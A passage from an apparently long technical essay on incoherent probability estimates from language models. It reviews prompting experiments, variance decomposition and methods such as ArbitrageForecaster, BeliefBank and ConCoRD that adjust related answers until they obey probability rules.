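Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. To test whether the weights caused the increase, Jhang averaged the estimates from the last column again with equal weights. The models' own weights were better than equal ones by only 0.05 to 0.07 points. So asking for weights did harm by changing the estimates that the models wrote, though the experiment doesn't show why.

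The weights did matter in an earlier trial with other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on base rates was 0.88 points with its own weights and 5.89 with equal ones, presumably because it put most of the weight on an estimate near the right answer. Equal weights are therefore not always safe, and a rule for combining estimates that works for one model may fail for another.

The second and third rows of the table also depend heavily on one model. Direct estimates had an average error of 7.89 points over four models, or about 31.6 in total. Gemma-4-26B's error fell by 31.5 points when it gave several weighted estimates, so its direct error must have been at least that large. The other three models therefore had almost no direct error, and asking them for several weighted estimates raised their average error by 2.8 points.

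Asking for five estimates can also introduce doubt where there should be none. In another experiment, Jhang told models that an outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was. The coherent answer is 100%. GPT-OSS 120B fell short by 7.2 points with a single estimate and 17.9 with five, and Qwen3-8B by 6.0 and 25.1. Sonnet 5.5's shortfall shrank from 24.9 points to 20.7. A request for five estimates may suggest to a model that the answer is uncertain, and an average of five different percentages can't be 100%.

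### Separate and joint answers

The sketch of Tomasz is one of 20 that Jhang wrote to test for the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tomasz can't be more likely to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. Each sketch had one statement that fitted the person and one that didn't. Each model estimated the probability of each statement, of both being true and of at least one being true, once in four separate calls and once in a single call.

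The table shows the average estimate for the combination minus the average estimate for the less fitting statement. The difference should never be positive.

| Model | Separate calls (95% interval) | One joint call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 (−3.9 to 0.4) | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.1) | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.1 (−1.0 to 1.5) | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 (−2.1 to −0.2) | −4.5 |
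| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.6 (3.2 to 17.1) | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 (8.0 to 19.1) | −2.8 |

In separate calls, GPT-OSS and Qwen clearly broke the rule on average. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large average excess, so more calls would not remove it. The other models followed the rule on average or came very close, although they may still have broken it on individual sketches.

In joint calls, every model's average satisfied the rule. Presenting the statements side by side may have led the models to assess Tomasz more carefully. But the joint prompt also makes the rule visible, so a model could satisfy it by giving the combination a smaller number than the statement above it, without changing its assessment of Tomasz. Both explanations would produce the same numbers. Jhang similarly points out that the joint format differs from the separate one in more than the visibility of the rule,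 so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to check whether the gain carries over to separate calls. Calls share no memory, but the experimenter could use the joint answers to predict the answer to a new question asked in a fresh call. For example, the chance that Tomasz drives a truck but doesn't belong to a club must equal the chance that he drives a truck minus the chance that he does both. Averaged over the sketches, this subtraction gives 1.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol's separate answers and 3.9% for its joint answers. If the model answered about 4% in a fresh call, the joint answers would reflect a judgment that it also makes elsewhere. If it answered about 1%, the joint format would have changed the numbers only where the model could see the rule.

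Qwen's separate answers imply a probability of −13%, which is impossible, so no answer to the new question could be consistent with them. Its joint answers imply 2.8%, but only a separate call could show whether Qwen would give a similar figure.

A second experiment suggests that joint answers can add up to closer to 100% without being more accurate. Four models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which was correct. Jhang asked for the probabilities in separate calls, in a joint call, and in a joint call with an instruction to make them add up to 100%. The table gives the average total, and the average error before and after rescaling each set of probabilities to total 100%.

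| | Average total | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 100.3% | 8.44 | 6.96 |
| Joint call | 101.1% | 7.63 | 7.40 |
| Joint call, told to reach 100% | 102.6% | 9.05 | 8.67 |

The separate answers look the most coherent in the first column because averaging cancelled out many totals that must have been well above or well below 100%. Rescaling cut their error by 1.5 points, and it would hardly have changed the error if every total had been close to 100%. The joint totals needed less correction, but after rescaling the joint answers were no more accurate than the separate ones, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The instruction to reach 100% produced the largest error and still didn't produce the right total.

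### Instructions to reason or to ignore

Writing out the arithmetic nearly eliminated the errors in the four-prompt experiment, including the gap between the success and failure wordings. By the definition used here, it removed that wording effect on the questions tested. But those questions include every number needed, so the model only has to calculate. Chain-of-thought prompting did not have a similar effect on the layout effects that Kang and colleagues measured, and reasoning had mixed effects on the value ladders.

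The same instruction can reduce inconsistency in one model and increase it in others. In an exploratory experiment, Jhang told models to write down a starting estimate, then the shift that the evidence justifies, then a final estimate, and not to copy percentages from the text. For Nemotron 3.5, this reduced the gap between estimates when the problem was described in terms of successes and in terms of failures from 21.9 points to 11.4. But the gap grew from 6.9 to 18.4 for Gemma and from 13.1 to 32.6 for GPT-4o-mini. The instruction suits problems that ask for an update on new evidence, but this problem called for a weighted average of two groups, so Gemma and GPT-4o-mini may have shifted an estimate that needed no shift. Each figure rests on only 12 pairs of questions.

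Telling a model to ignore something can work if the model can tell what to leave out. Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was in each of 90 everyday situations. In other calls, Jhang told them that the outcome had happened and asked them to reconstruct the earlier prediction, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. The table shows how many points the reconstructed predictions were above or below the originals.

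| Model | Told the outcome | Told the outcome and to set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 9.0 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −3.1 | −4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | −7.8 |

The instruction lowered three models' estimates by about 50 points. In the first column, three models are near 50 and the rest are much closer to zero, so the models may have been answering different questions. Some probably estimated the chance of the outcome from all the information they had. In that case, the instruction clarified the question more than it corrected a bias. With the instruction, most models overcorrected slightly, giving lower estimates than they had without being told the outcome.

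Other instructions of this kind have failed. Xu and colleagues found that judges kept 99% of their order bias when told to ignore the order. Jhang reports that Lou and Sun found stronger GPT models still drifted towards an irrelevant number in the prompt, even when told to ignore it or to reason step by step. But Takenami and colleagues saw less of this drift in reasoning models during price negotiations. It's safer to leave the outcome or the number out of the prompt where possible, because the model can't use information that is missing from a fresh call.

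Another proposed remedy is to change the response scale. Models that estimate a percentage sometimes repeat one that appears in the question. Jhang had four models answer on scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100. In a test that compared strings of text, the rate at which replies repeated a number from the question fell from 31% to between 1% and 2%. After converting the answers back into percentages, however, Jhang found no detectable change in how often they matched a percentage from the question. The unfamiliar scales had hidden the matches from the text comparison. Both scales also raised the average error by almost 7 points.

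### Dividing the variation between questions, prompts and models

Each of these experiments changes one or two things at a time. A crossed design changes several together: every model answers every question under every prompt, ideally more than once. The experimenter can then split an answer into parts:

answer = overall mean + question + prompt + model + interactions + noise

An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of factors. The table shows one model's long-run average answers to two questions under two prompts.

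| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Question B | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both prompts have a mean answer of 50, so the prompt by itself accounts for none of the variance, but every answer moves by 10 points when the prompt changes. Question A averages 15 points above the mean and question B 15 points below it, which predicts answers of 65 and 35 under both prompts. Each actual answer differs from its prediction by 5 points. Squaring 15 and 5 gives a variance of 225 for the questions and 25 for the interaction between question and prompt, or 90% and 10% of the total. Reporting only the prompt's own share would wrongly suggest that wording has no effect.

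With real data, the experimenter also has to run each cell several times, because with one call per cell the 5-point difference could be sampling noise.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* uses a crossed design to find where errors come from. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching, under several prompting strategies. The error in each rating is the squared gap between the model's score and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils learned, both on a standardised scale. The analysis divides the variation in these errors between transcripts, aspects, models, prompts and their interactions. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Combining models by requiring a unanimous vote, or by giving more weight to those with better test scores on teaching, made the ratings agree less well with what pupils learned.

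The 15% doesn't measure how much prompts change the ratings, because the measure of learning is noisy and its noise is the same for every model and prompt. If a class did unusually well by luck, all 16 models will seem to have underrated the lesson, and the analysis will attribute that error to the transcript. The share left for models and prompts would then be small even if the ratings varied a good deal between them.

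An experimenter could study inconsistency by measuring the residual instead of the error, such as the amount by which a model's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to more than 100%. Each way the residual varies then has its own remedy.

| Where the residual varies | What averaging would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Between repeats of one prompt | More calls |
| Between prompts, for the same model and questions | More prompts |
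| Between models, for the same questions | More models |
| Between questions, in the same way for all models and prompts | None of these |

An analysis of variance measures only differences, so the experimenter also has to report the average residual. If every model's probabilities for every pair of questions added up to 115% under every prompt, all the variances would be zero. Potash's data have everything this analysis needs except repeats of each wording.

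## Methods that adjust answers to related questions until they fit

Averaging can't reduce a residual inconsistency that is the same in every call, prompt and model, but a user can reduce it by collecting a model's answers to several related questions and adjusting the numbers until they obey the rules that connect them.

### Three repairs of the same two answers

Model L gives 70% for rain and 45% for no rain. Dividing both answers by their sum, 1.15, gives 61% for rain. A user could instead treat the 45% for no rain as a second estimate of 55% for rain, and average it with the 70% to get 62.5%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula from betting that gives 63%. Each method assigns the remaining probability to no rain, so all three results are coherent.

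The second column shows a model's answers, which add up to 110%. The repairs give nearly the same results here, but they differ more when an answer is close to 0% or 100%.

| Repair | Rain 70, no rain 45 | Rain 99, no rain 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide both by the sum | 61 and 39 | 90 and 10 |
| Average the two opinions about rain | 62.5 and 37.5 | 94 and 6 |
| Betting formula | 63 and 37 | 97 and 3 |

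The chance of a dry day in the second column is 10%, 6% or 3%, depending on the repair. That difference would matter to someone insuring an outdoor event, but all three pairs add up to 100%, so coherence is no reason to prefer one over the others.

Each repair is correct for a different kind of error. Dividing works if the model inflated both answers by the same factor, and averaging works if it added the same number of points to both. The betting formula works if the model raised both answers by the same amount in log-odds (0.32 for Model L). If only the answer about no rain is wrong, the best repair is to leave rain at 70% and change the other answer to 30%. A user would need other evidence to choose among these repairs, such as a record of how similar forecasts turned out.

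### The trader's guaranteed profit

The betting formula comes from an imaginary market that opens at the model's probabilities and pays a trader to improve them. The trader receives the change in the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A trader who moves the probability of rain from 0.70 to p receives ln p − ln 0.70 if it rains and ln(1 − p) − ln 0.30 if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative.

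The trader also moves the price of no rain from 0.45 to 1 − p, so that the two prices add up to one. The total profit is then

if it rains: ln(p / 0.70) + ln(p / 0.55)

if it stays dry: ln((1 − p) / 0.30) + ln((1 − p) / 0.45)

A higher p raises the profit if it rains and lowers it if it stays dry. The trader can only count on the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

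p / (1 − p) = √[(0.70 × 0.55) / (0.30 × 0.45)] = 1.69

This gives p = 0.628, and the trader earns 0.024 in either case, or 2.4 cents if the market pays in dollars. Averaging the log-odds of 70% and 55% gives the same p.

Paleka and colleagues use this guaranteed profit to measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule. The profit is zero for coherent forecasts. Answers of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite yield 1 cent, which the researchers treat as the threshold for a violation. The answers of 99% and 11% also add up to 110%, but they yield 5.7 cents because the logarithmic score gives more weight to errors near certainty.

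The method extends to other rules, such as those for conditional probabilities. For example, a bet on a power cut if there is a storm is called off if no storm comes. For most rules, no convenient formula gives the best prices, so a computer finds them numerically.

### Some coherent answer is always better

The trader's profit also equals the repaired forecast's gain in score over the original. On the logarithmic score, 63% and 37% beat Model L's answers by 0.024 whether or not it rains. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti connected betting and scoring in this way. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), he distinguished two senses of coherence. Forecasts are coherent in the first sense if no set of bets at the stated probabilities can guarantee a loss, and in the second if no rival set of forecasts has a lower Brier score in every outcome.

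*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves a more general result for proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report the probabilities they believe. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every outcome. No set beats a coherent one in every outcome. The scoring rule has to meet some conditions, which *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines. Continuous rules that add up the scores for separate questions, such as the Brier score, meet them.

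For two answers, the result is easy to see on a graph with the chance of rain on one axis and the chance of no rain on the other. All coherent pairs lie on the line between (1, 0), the truth if it rains, and (0, 1), the truth if it stays dry. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the truth. Model L's point, (0.70, 0.45), lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.625, 0.375). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to each end by 2 × 0.075², or about 0.011.

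The theorem doesn't guarantee that every coherent set beats the original. This table shows the total penalty for both answers.

| Answers for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 45, as given | 0.293 | 0.793 |
| 61 and 39, dividing by the sum | 0.306 | 0.741 |
| 62.5 and 37.5, averaging | 0.281 | 0.781 |
| 63 and 37, betting formula | 0.277 | 0.789 |

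Dividing each probability by their sum, perhaps the most common repair, increases the forecast's penalty if it rains. Only repairs that put the chance of rain between about 61.8% and 62.9% reduce the penalty whether or not it rains.

The guarantee also covers only the total penalty. If it rains, lowering the first answer from 70% to 62.5% raises its penalty from 0.09 to 0.14. The total still falls, because the penalty for the other answer drops from 0.20 to 0.14. But someone who only wanted to know about rain has a worse forecast. For that person, 62.5% scores better than 70% on average only if the true chance of rain is below about 66%.

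Even where the guarantee applies, the gain can be trivial. In the desert town where it rains one day in fifty, Model L's expected penalty is about 0.78, and averaging its two estimates reduces that by 0.011.

### An experiment with enforced rules

Paleka and colleagues built their repair into a program called ArbitrageForecaster. When a user asks it a question, it writes one or more related questions, gets a forecast for each from a language model, and adjusts the forecasts with the trader's method. It then returns only the adjusted answer to the original question, so the theorem about total penalties doesn't guarantee that the returned answer is better.

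They generated forecasts with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They enforced three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, paraphrases get the same answer, and forecasts obey the law of total probability. They then tested each version's adjusted forecasts on ten rules, most of which that version had not enforced. The table shows the average guaranteed profit in cents for some of these rules after four rounds of repair, on questions drawn from news articles.

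| Rule tested | No repair | Opposites enforced | Paraphrases enforced | Both enforced | Total probability enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Paraphrases | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total probability | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiplication | 6.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Average of all ten rules | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
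| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Enforcing the rule for opposites cut violations of that rule by about 90% but doubled violations of the multiplication rule. The fourth row gives the share of cases in which the forecast for "A and B" was incompatible with those for A and B, for example because it was higher than one of them. This share rose from 20% to 65%.

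Paleka and colleagues don't explain the increase, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a storm and a 10% chance of both a storm and a power cut. It also gives a 70% chance of no storm, but only a 30% chance of "not both a storm and a power cut", perhaps because the phrase is confusing. The repair leaves the storm at 30% but raises the chance of both events from 10% to 34%. The probabilities of each event and its opposite now add up to 100%, but a storm is now rated less likely than a storm together with a power cut.

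Even the enforced rules did not hold exactly. If a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, one round of repair moves the first two answers to about 55% and 65%. They still disagree because the program adjusts each one against a different paraphrase. Further rounds bring them closer by mixing in more distant paraphrases. Each repaired answer is then an average of the log-odds for several wordings, so enforcing agreement between paraphrases amounts to averaging over them.

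Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with the rules they had not enforced. In the last column, average violations did fall for all ten rules and the Brier score improved, but the share of opposites that failed the 1-cent threshold rose from 43% to 53%. Four rounds also combine 13 forecasts, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary averaging. The experiment doesn't compare the four-round result with a plain average of 13 answers to the original question. The published tables give no margins of error for the Brier scores.

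More consistent models tend to forecast better. Across the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the multiplication rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from the news. This is probably because models with more knowledge of the world give more accurate and more consistent answers. Adjusting a weaker model's answers afterwards doesn't add that knowledge. Potash's results fit this explanation, since his decompositions were seldom more accurate than the direct answers.

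Enforcing all ten rules was too expensive to test. One round would take 49 calls per question, including those that write the related questions, and would cost about 2 cents with GPT-4o mini. Each further round adjusts every answer that the previous one used, which multiplies the number of calls by 49. Four rounds would take nearly 6 million calls and cost about $2,500 for a single question.

### Earlier repairs of yes-or-no beliefs

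Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) had already tried a similar repair on true-or-false answers in *BeliefBank*. They asked a question-answering model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants, gave each answer a weight based on the model's confidence, and added 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A program called a constraint solver then looked for the set of verdicts that conflicted with the least total weight of answers and rules.

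Macaw, for instance, answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. A rule forbids this combination, so the solver had to reverse one of the answers. It rejected "vertebrate" because denying that a pine is a plant would also have conflicted with the answer that it is a tree. Overall, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 accuracy score, which reflects both missed truths and false claims, rose from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100.

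These rules improved accuracy because they contained knowledge about animals and plants. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules such as "nothing is both a fish and a bird" could rule out many of the false ones. By contrast, the rule that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 100% contains no information about the weather.

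Rules about the world can also be misleading. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linked those traits to cats. The dominance theorem does not rule out such errors, because it assumes that the rules are true and that a repaired answer can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the solver can only assign true or false.

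*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which replaces the handwritten rules with a second model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. With Macaw at the same size, ConCoRD raised F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The handwritten rules produced more consistent answers than ConCoRD (93.4%) but less accurate ones (F1 of 86.2).

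In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false. They then asked GPT-3 about each explanation and its negation, and looked for further explanations where the two answers conflicted. A solver chose the verdicts that best fitted them all. On three sets of true-or-false questions, the method scored 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2%, compared with 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% for self-consistency voting. Voting combined more explanations, so the number of samples doesn't account for the gain. But a separate model judged which statements contradicted each other, and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

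### Does enforced coherence remove the inconsistency?

Suppose a forecasting service always repairs Model L's answers before publishing them. Its customers see 62.5% for rain and 37.5% for no rain, and no one can profit from a mismatch between the two. The inconsistency is gone if we judge the service's procedure instead of the model's single calls. Similarly, someone who notices that their estimates add up to 115% and settles on 62% and 38% has fixed the problem, whatever their first impulse was.

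This argument is stronger when one repair covers all the questions together. For rain and wind, the service can assign a probability to each of the four combinations (both, rain only, wind only and neither) and calculate every answer by adding up the probabilities of the relevant combinations. The published answers will obey all the laws of probability, including rules that nobody chose to enforce. ArbitrageForecaster lacks this guarantee because it repairs each question separately. But the number of combinations doubles with every added event and exceeds a million for 20 events, so a service can only do this for small groups of questions.

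This adjustment arguably doesn't remove the inconsistency, because Model L still gives 45% for no rain in the next call. A person who revises an estimate usually uses the new one afterwards, for example when deciding whether to take an umbrella. A fresh call to the model has no access to the adjusted number, so its advice about the umbrella may conflict with the published forecast.

The service could put the repaired answers into later prompts. Kassner and colleagues tried something similar by adding three relevant earlier answers to Macaw's prompt before each new question. Macaw had answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included the statement that a swallow is not a fish. Adding earlier answers raised consistency from 72.5% to 81.0% without a solver. It can also spread mistakes. When the prompt included the false statement that a poodle is not a mammal,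 Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

Enforcement can therefore remove an inconsistency from a set of published numbers, but not from the model's judgments. That is enough for someone who uses only those numbers. Enforcing opposites in ArbitrageForecaster clearly masked inconsistency, since it made one rule nearly hold while violations of other rules grew.

### Training on coherence

Training could change the answer a model gives in a single call. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing a model during training by the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked against its probabilities. This penalty can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. For example, a bettor could sell Model L half of a $1 ticket on rain for 35 cents and half of a $1 ticket on no rain for 22.5 cents. The bettor takes in 57.5 cents and pays out 50 cents whether or not it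 rains, so the penalty is 0.075. Training would adjust the model's weights to reduce the penalty, which could change the answer to a fresh question about a dry day. Andrews reports no experiment, but cites several studies in which training made probabilities more coherent. In one, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its violations of the rules used by Paleka and colleagues fell even though the training had not targeted them. Training on coherence alone is riskier because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that answers 50% to every question satisfies all three of the rules that ArbitrageForecaster enforced.
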